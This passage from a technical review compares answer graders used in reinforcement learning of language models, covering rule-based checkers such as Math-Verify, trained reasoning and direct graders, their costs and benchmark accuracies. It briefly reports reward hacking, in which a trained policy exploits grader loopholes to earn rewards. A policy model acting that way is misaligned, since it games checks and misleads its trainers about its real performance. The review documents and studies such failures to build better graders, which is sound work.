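These percentages don't estimate how often the checkers fail on real responses. About half the rewrites tested spaces and punctuation, which a string normaliser is designed to remove. This helps explain why a string-based checker came first in Xin's audit while VERL came last in Huang and colleagues' comparison. The string normaliser also rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, but Xin didn't count these because it isn't claimed to handle them. The four configurations were therefore scored on different inputs, although the paper describes the inputs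 as identical. Neither Math-Verify figure applies to ordinary use, because Hugging Face's documentation gives the default as LaTeX and plain expressions together.

The audit shows that a checker's settings can change a large share of its verdicts, and users can change those settings without noticing. For example, PyTorch's reward code for competition mathematics compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed, but otherwise only strips spaces and compares strings. The same training script could therefore reward the answer 0.5 when the reference is 1/2 on one machine but not on another. Xin recommends that papers report the checker's name, version and extraction settings, and the version of its parsing software.

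### How a tolerance accepts wrong integers

Xin also found a false positive that depends only on the size of the reference answer. The SymPy cascade accepts a number r for the reference a* if

|r − a*| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |a*|.

This is a relative tolerance, so the permitted error grows with the reference. For a reference of 5,000 it is 0.5, so the checker rejects 5,001. For 10,000 it is exactly 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. For a reference of one million, it would accept an answer off by 100. Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more and none of the other 1,081. The other three configurations accepted none of the 1,287.

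Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, where the answer has to be exact. But the same tolerance is useful for decimals. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the reference is 600/7, or about 85.7143, and the response is 85.71. The cascade's rule would accept this response because the difference is about 0.004 and the tolerance is about 0.009. CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, a wrapper around Math-Verify, rounds to six decimal places by default, which would leave the two numbers different.

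A copy of grading code that the user hjkim00 posted on Hugging Face uses the same relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, with a warning in the comments that it has a "significant impact" on results for one dataset. The code also includes a commented-out alternative that treats integer references separately. It rounds the response and allows an absolute error of only 0.0001, so it would reject 10,001 for 10,000.

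### What rules have in their favour

Rule-based checkers take little compute. Xin's whole audit ran on five machines without GPUs. In Xu and colleagues' training runs, rechecking rejected answers with a small direct grader added about 6% to the time per step. Their grader that wrote out an analysis first took 53.7 hours, compared with 18.7 for the direct one.

A rule-based checker also gives the same verdict every time if the software and settings stay the same and no computation times out. Reasoning graders often don't, because people commonly sample their output at random, as Huang and colleagues did with the DeepSeek models they tested as graders.

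When a rule-based checker makes a mistake, a programmer can find the line of code that caused it. A programmer reading the cascade's code can see that its tolerance becomes unsafe at 10,000, and a short change would fix it. The full stops and line breaks that caused most of Math-Verify's failures in Xin's audit should be about as easy to handle. Answers in ordinary language are much harder, because no list of rules will cover every way of saying "any odd number of participants".

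The most important advantage of rules is that they accept few wrong answers. A strict checker accepts a wrong answer only when that answer turns into the same expression as the reference, which rarely happens by accident. It can happen when the clean-up step discards something that matters. Math-Verify drops units, for example, so a response of 10 m might match a reference of 10 cm.

A precision of 99% makes rules look slightly safer than they are when most responses are correct. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify's precision was 98.8% and its recall 87.7%. If 800 of 1,000 responses were correct, Math-Verify would accept about 702 of those and 9 of the 200 incorrect ones, a false positive rate of just over 4%, which is still low. In the MATH-500 comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model grader accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses and rejected more correct ones than the rules did.

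An acceptance from a rule-based checker is therefore much more trustworthy than a rejection. So both Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues applied the rules first and sent only the rejected responses to a language model.

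## How a reasoning grader works and how it is trained

Math-Verify receives only two parsed answers, but a reasoning grader also receives the question and often the whole response. This context helps it work out, for example, whether C_n^4 means a number of combinations or a fourth power. The grader's prompt contains the marking instructions, the question, the reference answer and the response, and a short program extracts the verdict from the grader's output.

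### From prompt to verdict

Developers can show the grader the whole response or only the extracted final answer. Showing only the answer makes the prompt much shorter. In SCI-VerifyBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, reference answers average 25 tokens and responses 2,980, so most of each response is working that doesn't count toward the grade. But extraction can fail for the same reasons as in a rule-based checker. Reasoning models often write several candidate answers, including ones they later reject, and a text pattern can pick the wrong one. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives its grader the whole response and has it find the final answer.

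Zheng and colleagues also include the whole response, and their prompt lists the grader's steps in order. The grader first checks whether the response is valid. A response is invalid if it breaks off, repeats itself, refuses to answer, or retracts its answer. Next, the grader decides whether the question requires an exact match or allows equivalent forms. It then compares the final answer with the reference step by step and ends with a letter: A for correct, B for incorrect, or C for invalid.

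The following grader trace is invented. It uses the question about the particle's path, and the response contains a sign error that the model corrects before the end.

> The response is complete and doesn't repeat itself.
>
> It first gives 3y = 2x + 20, then finds a sign error. Its final answer is 3y = 2x − 20.
>
> The reference answer is y = 2x/3 − 20/3. Multiplying both sides by 3 gives 3y = 2x − 20, which is the final answer in the response.
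>
> The question asks for an equation and doesn't require a particular form. The reference doesn't restrict x, so the response doesn't have to either.
>
> Final judgment: A

The verdict has to come last. If the model wrote the letter first, the comparison could justify the verdict but couldn't change it.

Other graders end with YES or NO, or with a verdict in JSON, a data format that programs can read and that can hold more than one mark. *StructVRM* (2025), a paper from ByteDance's Seed team, presents a grader for questions with several parts. The grader first writes the basis for its scores, then gives a JSON list with a 1 or a 0 for each part. A response that gets three of four parts right earns 0.75. Under Zheng and colleagues' instructions, the same response would count as incorrect and earn nothing.

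### Averaging several verdicts

One remedy for verdicts that vary from run to run is to run the grader K times and average the results:

s(q, a*, y) = (1/K) × [P(Yes | q, a*, y, c₁) + … + P(Yes | q, a*, y, c_K)]

Here c₁ to c_K are the K written comparisons, and each term is the probability the grader assigns to the verdict "Yes" after writing that comparison. If three comparisons give probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10, the average is about 0.68, and a grader with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the response. The verifier by Zhang and colleagues, which averaged 32 checks, uses the same formula without a*.

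Averaging helps most when the mistakes are independent. If each comparison independently has a 10% chance of a wrong verdict, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the grader can't interpret a chemical notation, it will probably misread it in every comparison, and the average will be wrong too. Averaging K comparisons also takes K times as much compute.

Zheng and colleagues ran their graders at temperature 0, which means the model always picks its most probable next token. This makes verdicts much more repeatable without extra computation, but a grader that misjudges a response will usually misjudge it every time.

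### Learning to grade from examples and from rewards

A capable chat model can follow a grading prompt without special training. Developers train graders so that smaller models can grade answers in fewer tokens and with fewer mistakes.

The simplest way to train a reasoning grader is to have it imitate written examples. The Kimi Team trained the grader in *Kimi k1.5* this way, on about 800,000 examples. It learned to predict each next token, and so to reproduce both the style of comparison and the final JSON verdict. The team used it for reinforcement learning instead of their direct grader because the reasoning grader did better in manual spot checks. They describe the two graders in only a few sentences and don't explain where the labels or the reasoning came from.

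*StructVRM* describes how its grader's training data was made. Several models answered each question, and an internal language model graded the answers using a strict marking prompt. Filtering out badly formatted, incomplete or inconsistent gradings left more than 200,000 examples. The new grader therefore learned mostly from the internal model's verdicts.

Reinforcement learning can train a grader without example reasoning. Each grading exercise has a label that gives the correct verdict, just as a mathematics problem has a reference answer. The model can write any comparison of the answer with the reference, and it receives a reward if its verdict matches the label. A simple string match is enough to check the verdict, so training doesn't require a second language model.

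*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), another report from ByteDance's Seed team, describes a grader trained in this way. The team first built the Seed-Verifier, which applies principles written by people and answers YES or NO to whether the response's answer is essentially equivalent to the reference. They then treated grading as a task with known answers and trained a model on it alongside other mathematical reasoning tasks. This model, the Seed-Thinking-Verifier, writes a detailed comparison before giving its verdict.

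According to the team, the written reasoning significantly reduces three faults of the Seed-Verifier. The first is reward hacking, in which the policy exploits loopholes to earn rewards without understanding the problem. The second is inconsistency. When one answer was 2¹⁹ and the other 524288, the Seed-Verifier sometimes output YES and sometimes NO. The third is failure on unusual cases that need closer analysis. The team reports only overall accuracy, so its figures don't show how much reasoning helped with each fault.

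The Seed team also changed the questions to make grading easier. They turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions, which are harder to guess, and modified some mathematics problems so that the answers were integers. To find wrong reference answers, they had strong models answer each question several times. If the models agreed with one another but not with the reference answer, human experts checked the reference answer.

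### SCI-Verifier's two stages

Zheng and colleagues trained SCI-Verifier with both imitation and reinforcement learning, in versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They started from base models, which predict text but haven't been trained to follow instructions.

Their training set has about 14,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a label. People labelled some of them, but a panel of five language models labelled most. The team dropped examples on which the panel disagreed substantially, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but also removes some of the hardest examples.

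The first stage teaches the model to write short comparisons. Large models wrote many comparisons for the training examples, and the team discarded the bad ones, a method called rejection sampling. They kept only the closing summary from models that reason at length before answering, and discarded comparisons from other models that were too long or badly structured. They then fine-tuned the small models on the remaining comparisons for two passes. Their settings limit each training sequence to 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than the average response in their benchmark. The limit may apply only to the grader's own text, or the training code may have cut off long examples.

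The second stage uses DAPO, a variant of the Group Relative Policy Optimization described earlier. For each example, the grader being trained writes a group of comparisons, each with a verdict. During training, the team filtered out examples that were too hard and examples that were too easy, meaning that every verdict in the group was right.

The data was balanced so that half of the responses were correct. If 80% had been correct, a grader could have been right 80% of the time by always accepting. With balanced data, this strategy succeeds only half the time, so the grader has to compare each answer with the reference to do better.

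The reward for each output is the sum of two terms:

R = R_align + P_overlong

R_align rewards a verdict that matches the label. P_overlong penalises long outputs. If |o| is the output's length in tokens, then

- P_overlong = 0, if |o| ≤ L_max
- P_overlong = −λ × (|o| − L_max) / L_buffer, if L_max < |o| ≤ L_max + L_buffer
- P_overlong = −∞, if |o| > L_max + L_buffer

The settings list a maximum length of 2,048 tokens and a buffer of 1,024. An output of 2,560 tokens is halfway through the buffer, so its penalty is −λ/2. With λ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, a correct output of that length would get a total reward of 0.5, and one of 3,072 tokens would get 0. The training code can't apply the infinite penalty literally, because a single output that received it would make the group's average reward −∞ and leave the update undefined. The code has to use a large finite penalty or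 stop the grader at 3,072 tokens.

The finished graders average about 390 to 700 tokens per verdict on three benchmarks, well below the point where the penalty starts. The short examples in the first stage therefore probably did more than the penalty to keep the outputs short. When the team fine-tuned on complete reasoning instead, the outputs became much longer but no more accurate.

General-Verifier is a smaller model trained entirely by imitation. According to *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), which uses it as a baseline, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on data generated by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much larger Google model. General-Verifier judges whether the predicted answer and the reference are equivalent, given the question. The reward in that set-up depends on this verdict, the length of the answer, and whether the response has the right format, such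 as a boxed final answer.

### How direct graders learn

Direct graders learn from the same kinds of labelled examples but predict only the verdict. Most of the work goes into choosing the examples.

Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 models on 24 data sets. They selected 36,941 for training and had GPT-4o label each one twice, using different prompts. People then checked the harder mathematics problems and the examples where GPT-4o's two labels differed. To cover more ways of writing the same answer, the team generated three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical reference answer. They renumbered multiple-choice options and added or removed wrong ones. They also rewrote final sentences using over 1,000 patterns, such as changing "The answer is B" to "The most appropriate answer is B".

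This brought the training set to 43,204 examples. The team used it to train 14 graders, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with QLoRA. This method saves memory by storing the original model in compressed form and training only a small set of added weights.

CompassVerifier, which earlier sections mentioned as a direct grader, began with a much larger pool. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, collected over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models and filtered them in three steps:

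1. Three Qwen2.5 models gave direct verdicts. If all three agreed, the team removed the example as too easy.
2. DeepSeek-V3 graded the remaining examples with reasoning, using several prompts. If its verdicts agreed, the example went into the training pool.
3. People labelled the rest, most of which became test examples.

The first step also removes any example on which all three models made the same mistake. Because of the second step, many of CompassVerifier's labels came from a model that reasoned before giving its verdict. CompassVerifier learned to predict those verdicts in a single token, without access to the reasoning behind them.

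Liu and colleagues added three kinds of artificial examples. For the first, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote reference answers in up to three equivalent forms, and a symbolic algebra program checked each one. For the second, experts reviewed 5,000 examples and recorded why graders had failed on them. The team grouped these reasons into more than 20 error types and used them as templates for new examples. For the third, the team reworded the grading prompts and cut off parts of long responses, so that the grader wouldn't depend on one format.

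A model trained this way can sometimes still reason if the prompt asks for it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on SCI-VerifyBench, CompassVerifier-32B wrote an average of 212 tokens per verdict, but it wrote only one on two other benchmarks. A paper that reports results for "CompassVerifier" therefore needs to specify whether the model reasoned or gave only a verdict.

Nearly all these graders, direct or reasoning, were trained partly on labels from other language models. Checking by hand the answers on which the labelling models disagree catches many wrong labels, but misses those on which the models agree. A new grader can learn these shared mistakes, and more training on the same labels won't remove them.

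### Combining models with code

The most common way to combine rules with a language model is to run a rule-based checker first and send the model only the responses the checker rejects. Suppose 400 of 1,000 responses are correct, and the checker accepts 360 of these and none of the incorrect ones. The model then receives 640 responses, 40 of them correct. If it misgrades 5% of the correct responses and 5% of the incorrect ones, it accepts 38 of the 40 correct and 30 of the 600 incorrect.

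| | Correct responses accepted | Incorrect responses accepted | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Model alone | 380 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Rules, then model | 398 | 30 | 640 |

In this invented example, the combination misses fewer correct answers than either grader alone, but it accepts every wrong answer that the model accepts, because the rules can't overrule the model. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, because the 40 correct answers that the rules missed are probably written in unusual ways, and the model may miss more than 5% of them. When the policy is weak, most responses are wrong and go to the model anyway, so running the rules first saves few model calls.

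#### Graders that can run programs

Language models make arithmetic mistakes, and a program can do some of the calculations for them. Suppose a question asks for the speed of an electron accelerated from rest through 100 volts. The reference is 5.93 × 10⁶ m/s, and the response gives √(2eV/m), where V is 100 volts and e and m are the electron's charge and mass. To compare them, the grader has to look up two constants, multiply, divide and take a square root. One line of Python can do this reliably.

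Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *CoSineVerifier*, built a grader with 4 billion parameters that can call a Python interpreter and a unit converter. It first decides whether it needs a tool. If so, it writes the code, a separate program runs it and returns the result, and the grader then gives its verdict. The team had found that calculation errors were the most common cause of failure in existing graders. One of their examples is comparing matrices with hundreds of entries, which a program can do much more easily than a model working in text.

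Training again has two stages, because the original model wasn't good enough at calling tools and reinforcement learning alone therefore made it worse. In the first stage, the team collected 29,339 gradings that used a tool and reached the right verdict. They deleted the model's private reasoning and dropped anything longer than 200 tokens. They also excluded the tools' output from the training objective so that the grader wouldn't learn to imitate it.

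For the second stage, OpenAI's o3 wrote new grading questions modelled on ones that the grader had found hard. The team kept those on which the grader failed and repeated the process four times, ending with 9,456 examples. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the verdict was correct and the grader had used a tool, or a penalty of 0.5 if it was wrong and the grader hadn't. This gives four possible totals:

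| | Tool used | No tool used |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −0.5 |

Feng and colleagues intended this to encourage effective tool use. But in both rows, using a tool adds 0.5 to the reward whether or not the tool helped. The formula doesn't discourage unnecessary calls, such as one to compare 4 with 4. The grader still got better at using its tools. Among gradings with a tool call, the share of correct verdicts rose from 76% after the first stage to 90% after the second.

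#### Code that can abstain

*AutoVerifier* uses a library of small code modules, each for a particular kind of answer. Each module can return "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". The modules run in a fixed order, and the first "correct" or "incorrect" verdict is final. If they all abstain, GPT-5.4-Mini grades the response. Unlike a rules-first system, *AutoVerifier* lets code reject answers as well as accept them.

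Language models write the modules. First, the current grader marks 5,000 labelled examples. GPT-5.5 then sorts the grader's mistakes into recurring types and drafts a "rule card" for each, specifying when the rule applies, how to compare the answers, and when to abstain. If the comparison can be written as reliable code, GPT-5.5 writes or repairs a module. Otherwise, the lesson goes into the prompt for GPT-5.4-Mini.

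A new module has to pass four checks before it joins the library. It must give the right verdict on the examples that motivated it. On similar examples with a different answer, it must either abstain or be right. It must cover something that existing modules don't, and it must cause no new errors when the system marks all 5,000 examples again. Of 200 archived candidates, 20 passed all four checks. When the researchers required only the first check, 95 of 186 candidates passed, but they introduced 36 errors on the full set and 286 on the similar examples.

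One revision concerned a genetics problem whose reference answer was the genotype AaCCRr. The response gave AaCCrr, which is wrong because capital and lowercase letters stand for different versions of a gene, but code that ignores case would treat the two as identical. The revised module preserves case in such identifiers and rejects the response. It abstains if the reference identifier appears anywhere in the response, since the model might have given the right answer elsewhere.

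On four benchmarks with a total of 8,295 examples, the modules settled 2,665 (32%) without calling the model, rejecting the response in 989 of them. The modules cost almost nothing to run, but the recorded coding sessions for building them used about 7 billion tokens, mostly repeated input, which would cost around $5,100 at GPT-5.5's prices. A laboratory that grades millions of responses could recover that cost, but someone marking a single benchmark probably wouldn't.

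### Common failures

A grader that is given the question may start solving it. If the problem is hard, the grader's own solution may be wrong, and it might then reject a response that matches the reference. Solving the problem also takes far more tokens than comparing the answers. Zheng and colleagues forbid it three times in one prompt, which suggests that a single instruction wasn't enough. But a complete ban would cause other mistakes on questions with many correct answers, such as those that ask for an eigenvector.

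Graders also reason for too long about easy cases. On SCI-VerifyBench, the general reasoning model Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote an average of 4,601 tokens per verdict, over 50% more than the average length of the responses it graded.

Inconsistent verdicts are common enough to be useful in training. Feng and colleagues had three models each grade 1.14 million examples three times. The nine verdicts disagreed on about 64,000 examples, or 5.6%. They built their training data from these examples and sent the most disputed ones to o3. Zheng and colleagues removed disputed examples from their training set. Disagreement can mean that an example is difficult or that its label is unreliable, so a team that keeps such examples needs a better source of labels.

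Some mistakes come from comparing the answers correctly but ignoring what the question asked for. Liu and colleagues found that models accept any equivalent formula even when the task was to simplify an expression. When a reference lists several acceptable answers, a model may wrongly require the response to include them all. General-purpose models often fail to detect that a response has been cut off or has started repeating itself. CompassVerifier's "invalid" verdict covers such responses, which Liu and colleagues consider especially open to reward hacking.

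### What a verdict costs

Zheng and colleagues counted how many tokens each grader wrote per verdict on SCI-VerifyBench.

| Grader | Average tokens written per verdict |
|---|---|
| xVerify-8B (direct) | 1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 110 |
| CompassVerifier-32B, with reasoning | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 385 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 491 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,033 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,467 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4,601 |

Larger models don't always write more. GPT-oss-120B wrote the least of the graders that reasoned. Training can shorten the output. Feng and colleagues found that CoSineVerifier averaged 95 tokens on three benchmarks, while the model they trained it from averaged 870. These counts don't include the time spent waiting for the tools.

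Reasoning raises the cost of grading by much less than the factor of a hundred or more that the written-token counts in the table might suggest, because every grader also has to read the prompt. Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 to grade their 6,122 test responses with GPT-4o giving direct verdicts and $20.15 with reasoning, an increase of 54%. The cost per verdict was about 0.21 cents without reasoning and 0.33 cents with it.

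In reinforcement learning, the grader generates tokens in addition to the policy's. If one training step uses 512 questions with eight responses each, and the responses are as long as those in SCI-VerifyBench, the policy generates about 12.2 million tokens for its 4,096 responses. At the rates in the table, grading them would take another 2 million tokens with SCI-Verifier-8B, 18.8 million with Qwen3-235B-A22B, and 4,096 with a direct grader. A grader with short reasoning therefore adds about a sixth to the tokens generated in each step, though the compute per token also depends on the size of each model. Averaging over 32 comparisons would raise SCI-Verifier-8B's total to about 64 million tokens, more than five times the policy's.

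## Accuracy measured against human labels

A reasoning grader may write hundreds of tokens where a direct grader writes one, so its verdicts ought to be more accurate. Several studies have compared graders' verdicts with human labels, but they differ in who labelled the responses, how many they used and how they chose them. These differences affect the scores so much that readers can't directly compare percentages from different test sets.

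### Checks by two laboratories on their own graders

In manual spot checks for *Kimi k1.5*, the direct grader was right about 84.4% of the time and the reasoning grader about 98.5%, or roughly one mistake in six verdicts compared with one in 67. *Kimi k1.5* doesn't report how many verdicts were checked, how they were chosen or who checked them.

*Seed1.5-Thinking*, a paper from ByteDance, compares two graders on 456 examples labelled by hand. The Seed-Verifier, which only answers YES or NO, was right on 82.7% of them (79 mistakes), and the Seed-Thinking-Verifier, which reasons first, was right on 99.3% (3 mistakes). ByteDance chose these examples because the Seed-Verifier couldn't handle them consistently, so 82.7% understates its usual accuracy. On the training examples, the Seed-Verifier scored over 98% and the Seed-Thinking-Verifier over 99%.

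Both results favour the reasoning grader by a wide margin. Neither team tested a rule-based checker, so their figures can't show how much either kind of model improves on one.

### Answers on which Math-Verify and o3 disagree

*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a paper from Meta, tests whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, can be trusted over Math-Verify to score the paper's benchmark. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B answered the benchmark's problems, and both graders checked the extracted answers. The researchers then sampled 200 answers on which the graders disagreed, 100 accepted only by Math-Verify and 100 accepted only by o3.

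Eight people labelled the answers, two for each answer, and the 168 answers on which both agreed became a test set called Principia VerifyBench. The annotators judged 75 of these equivalent to the reference and 93 not equivalent.

Of the two graders, only o3 was right on 158 of these answers (94.05%), and only Math-Verify was right on the other 10 (5.95%). The team then ran eight more graders on the same answers.

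| Grader | Kind | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Rules | 5.95% | 5.38% | 6.67% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | Trained to grade | 82.74% | 83.13% | 93.24% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | Trained to grade | 81.55% | 90.74% | 65.33% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | Trained to grade | 88.69% | 93.75% | 80.00% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Trained to grade | 91.66% | 94.20% | 86.67% |
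| Qwen3-4B | General-purpose | 92.26% | 89.74% | 93.33% |
| Qwen3-14B | General-purpose | 93.45% | 92.21% | 94.67% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General-purpose | 94.64% | 95.83% | 92.00% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | 95.24% | 97.18% | 92.00% |
| o3 | General-purpose | 94.05% | 93.33% | 93.33% |

Math-Verify's very low score covers only answers on which it disagreed with o3. Nobody labelled the answers on which the two graders agreed, which were probably the majority.

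The precision and recall figures imply that Math-Verify accepted 93 of the 168 answers, and that the annotators judged 88 of those 93 to be wrong. This is surprising given the earlier evidence that rules accept few wrong answers. The team deliberately looked for answers that only Math-Verify had accepted, so the result doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but it does show that they happen when the answers are matrices, intervals or piecewise functions. One possible cause is that Math-Verify finds and parses only part of a long answer.

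The CompassVerifier models lost most of their points by rejecting correct answers. The smallest rejected 26 of the 75. General-Verifier had the opposite problem and accepted 14 wrong answers. Its percentages are consistent only if it also gave no usable verdict on about ten others. Qwen3-4B, which has no special training in grading, judged one more answer correctly than CompassVerifier-32B, a model eight times its size.

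The differences among the general-purpose models are tiny. One answer is worth 0.6 percentage points, so GPT-OSS-120B's lead over o3 comes from two answers. The two GPT-OSS models were also grading answers they had written.

### VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard

Yan and colleagues built a larger test set from more ordinary questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, collected from 41 public sources. They had 22 models answer 8,000 of these questions, which gave 176,000 responses. They used preliminary labels from Llama-3.3-70B to pick two apparently correct and two apparently incorrect responses to each question. At least two people then labelled each selected response, and a third settled any disagreement.

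VerifyBench has 1,000 questions, 250 for each of four answer types, and each question has one correct and one incorrect response. A grader that accepted every response would therefore score 50%, as would one that rejected every response.

For VerifyBench-Hard, the team collected about 1.45 million responses from 18 open models and had five strong models grade them. They kept responses on which the five split three to two, sampled 2,000 of these across subjects and sources, and had people label them in the same way. After the team removed unsuitable items, 1,000 responses remained, of which 709 were incorrect, so a grader could score 70.9% by rejecting everything.

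On VerifyBench, Math-Verify scored 66.95%. The best models were GPT-OSS-120B at 95.85% and Qwen3-32B at 95.80%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 95.15%. The direct graders scored slightly lower, at 92.55% for CompassVerifier-32B and 91.95% for xVerify-8B. Training to grade made more difference to small models. xVerify-0.5B scored 82.5%, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B, without that training, scored 60.95%.

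VerifyBench-Hard produced a very different ranking. GPT-OSS-120B and CompassVerifier-32B tied for first with 87.90%. The paper's text gives 72.4% as the best score, but its table lists many higher ones. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and Qwen3-32B scored 71.8%, hardly better than a grader that rejects every response. Math-Verify beat both with 76.0%, mainly because so many of the responses were wrong.

Llama-3.3-70B scored only 54.7%. Both it and Qwen3-32B were among the five models used to select the responses. When five verdicts split three to two, at most 60% of them can be right.

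### A test set in four sciences

The other VerifyBench, by Li and colleagues, covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Subject experts chose questions from university courses and national or international competitions. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answered each question once, giving 3,989 responses.

Two annotators labelled each response and a third person reviewed the labels. Two annotators also rechecked 200 questions from each subject, and the agreement scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.92. The team don't describe choosing responses on which graders disagreed, so the set is probably closer than VerifyBench-Hard to the responses a grader is given in practice. Their main comparison includes only open models as graders, and no rule-based checker.

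These are some of the results when graders received the whole response and could write up to 4,000 tokens:

| Grader | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I (direct) | 90.06% | 85.47% |
| xVerify-9B-C (direct) | 90.86% | 88.66% |
| General-Verifier (reasoning) | 79.01% | 93.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 81.85% | 93.50% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 84.38% | 90.79% |
| Qwen3-14B (reasoning) | 91.11% | 93.68% |
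| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 84.69% | 90.31% |

Of these comparisons, this one is the least favourable to reasoning graders. The best reasoning grader beat the best direct grader by a quarter of a percentage point, and the others did clearly worse. Every reasoning grader in the table had higher recall than the direct graders, so those with low accuracy must have accepted many more wrong answers.

Li and colleagues gave every grader xVerify's own prompt, which also favoured xVerify. That could help explain why Qwen3-32B scored over six points lower than the smaller Qwen3-14B, though the paper doesn't test this.

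### VerifierBench and SCI-VerifyBench

Liu and colleagues drew the VerifierBench test set from the hand-labelled examples in CompassVerifier's data. According to Zheng and colleagues, VerifierBench has 2,817 examples in mathematics, science, general knowledge and general reasoning.

For SCI-VerifyBench, Zheng and colleagues had eight models answer more than 15,000 questions, which gave over 100,000 responses. They added the rewritten reference answers described earlier. Five language models then judged all of these answers, and the team sent people the 5,000 examples on which those five disagreed most.

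At least two people with a bachelor's degree or higher labelled each example, and a third gave an opinion if they disagreed. Only examples on which all the experts agreed could enter the test set, and the team preferred those where the experts had overruled the models. In each subject, the test set has 350 real responses and the 150 rewritten answers. About half of the 2,500 examples are correct.

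The table shows accuracy on four of these test sets. VerifyBench-Hard appears twice because Zheng and colleagues ran it again with their own prompt, letting general-purpose models reason. A dash means the papers give no score.

| Grader | VerifyBench | Hard, original test | Hard, retest | VerifierBench | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 66.95% | 76.00% | – | – | – |
| xVerify-8B | 91.95% | 83.10% | 83.20% | 78.03% | 75.16% |
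| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55% | 87.90% | 88.30% | 89.88% | 78.00% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.25% | 54.70% | 85.20% | 79.84% | 78.64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.00% | 70.90% | 84.40% | 85.55% | 74.52% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.80% | 70.60% | 86.80% | 88.36% | 75.64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.85% | 87.90% | – | – | 81.16% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 90.40% | 91.80% | 84.92% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | – | – | 90.30% | 93.01% | 86.28% |

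SCI-Verifier-8B came first on SCI-VerifyBench with 86.28%, ahead of GPT-5 with 84.92%, a difference of 34 responses out of 2,500. SCI-Verifier had an advantage because its training examples came from the same pool of questions and rewritten answers as the test. But it also did about as well as GPT-5 on two test sets built by other teams, which is a strong result for a model with 8 billion parameters. It was ahead by 1.2 points on VerifierBench and behind by a single response on VerifyBench-Hard.

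CompassVerifier-32B did well on VerifierBench, its developers' own test set, where it gave its verdict in a single token. It scored nearly 12 points lower on SCI-VerifyBench, although it wrote some reasoning there. xVerify-8B, which never writes out reasoning, was last or close to last on every test set Zheng and colleagues used.

The two VerifyBench-Hard columns contain the same responses and labels. The two trained graders scored nearly the same both times, but the general-purpose models gained 13 to 31 points on the retest. Llama-3.3-70B first scored far below what it would have scored by rejecting every response, then reached 85.2%. The prompt changed, and the models may also have reasoned more, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

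Zheng and colleagues tested the prompt's effect separately by replacing their prompt with xVerify's, which they modified to allow reasoning. On VerifyBench-Hard, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct fell from 88.7% to 75.4% and CompassVerifier-32B from 88.3% to 84.7%, while SCI-Verifier-8B lost only 0.6 points. But on SCI-VerifyBench, the new prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B from 70.3% to 78.1%. Using another team's prompt could therefore change a general-purpose model's published score by more than ten points.

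### Scores on transformed answers

Zheng and colleagues also measured accuracy on the rewritten answers separately. GPT-5 judged fewer than half of them correctly in both mathematics and physics. Both versions of SCI-Verifier did substantially better.

GPT-5 scored 82.6% overall in mathematics, or 413 of 500. If the separate test used the benchmark's 150 rewritten answers per subject, GPT-5 got at most 74 of those right in mathematics, so it must have been right on at least 339 of the 350 real responses, or about 97%. The same calculation for physics gives at least 85%. In that case, most of its mistakes in mathematics were on answers that a language model had deliberately rewritten, rather than on answers that models had given to real questions.

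These low scores have at least two possible explanations. Zheng and colleagues interpret them as GPT-5 failing to recognise equivalent answers. But they also list Taylor expansions among the transformations that make mathematics and physics hard, and a grader has a good case for rejecting an expansion that only approximates the reference. Under a strict reading of their labelling rule, the experts would have rejected such expansions too. If the experts were more lenient, GPT-5 lost some points for defensible verdicts, whereas SCI-Verifier would have learned the experts' conventions in training.

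### The standing in August 2026

The general-purpose models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and laboratories have since released much stronger ones. *AutoVerifier* (August 2026), the most recent comparison, reports average accuracies of 65.80% for Math-Verify, 89.37% for CompassVerifier-32B and 93.05% for AutoVerifier itself, which combines code modules with GPT-5.4-Mini.

Some averages in the table cover fewer benchmarks than others, so small differences between graders may only reflect which benchmarks were included. The gap of more than 20 points between Math-Verify and the other two is probably too large to explain this way. The gap between AutoVerifier and CompassVerifier-32B is much smaller, but at face value it means about a third fewer mistakes.

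### Accuracy by subject

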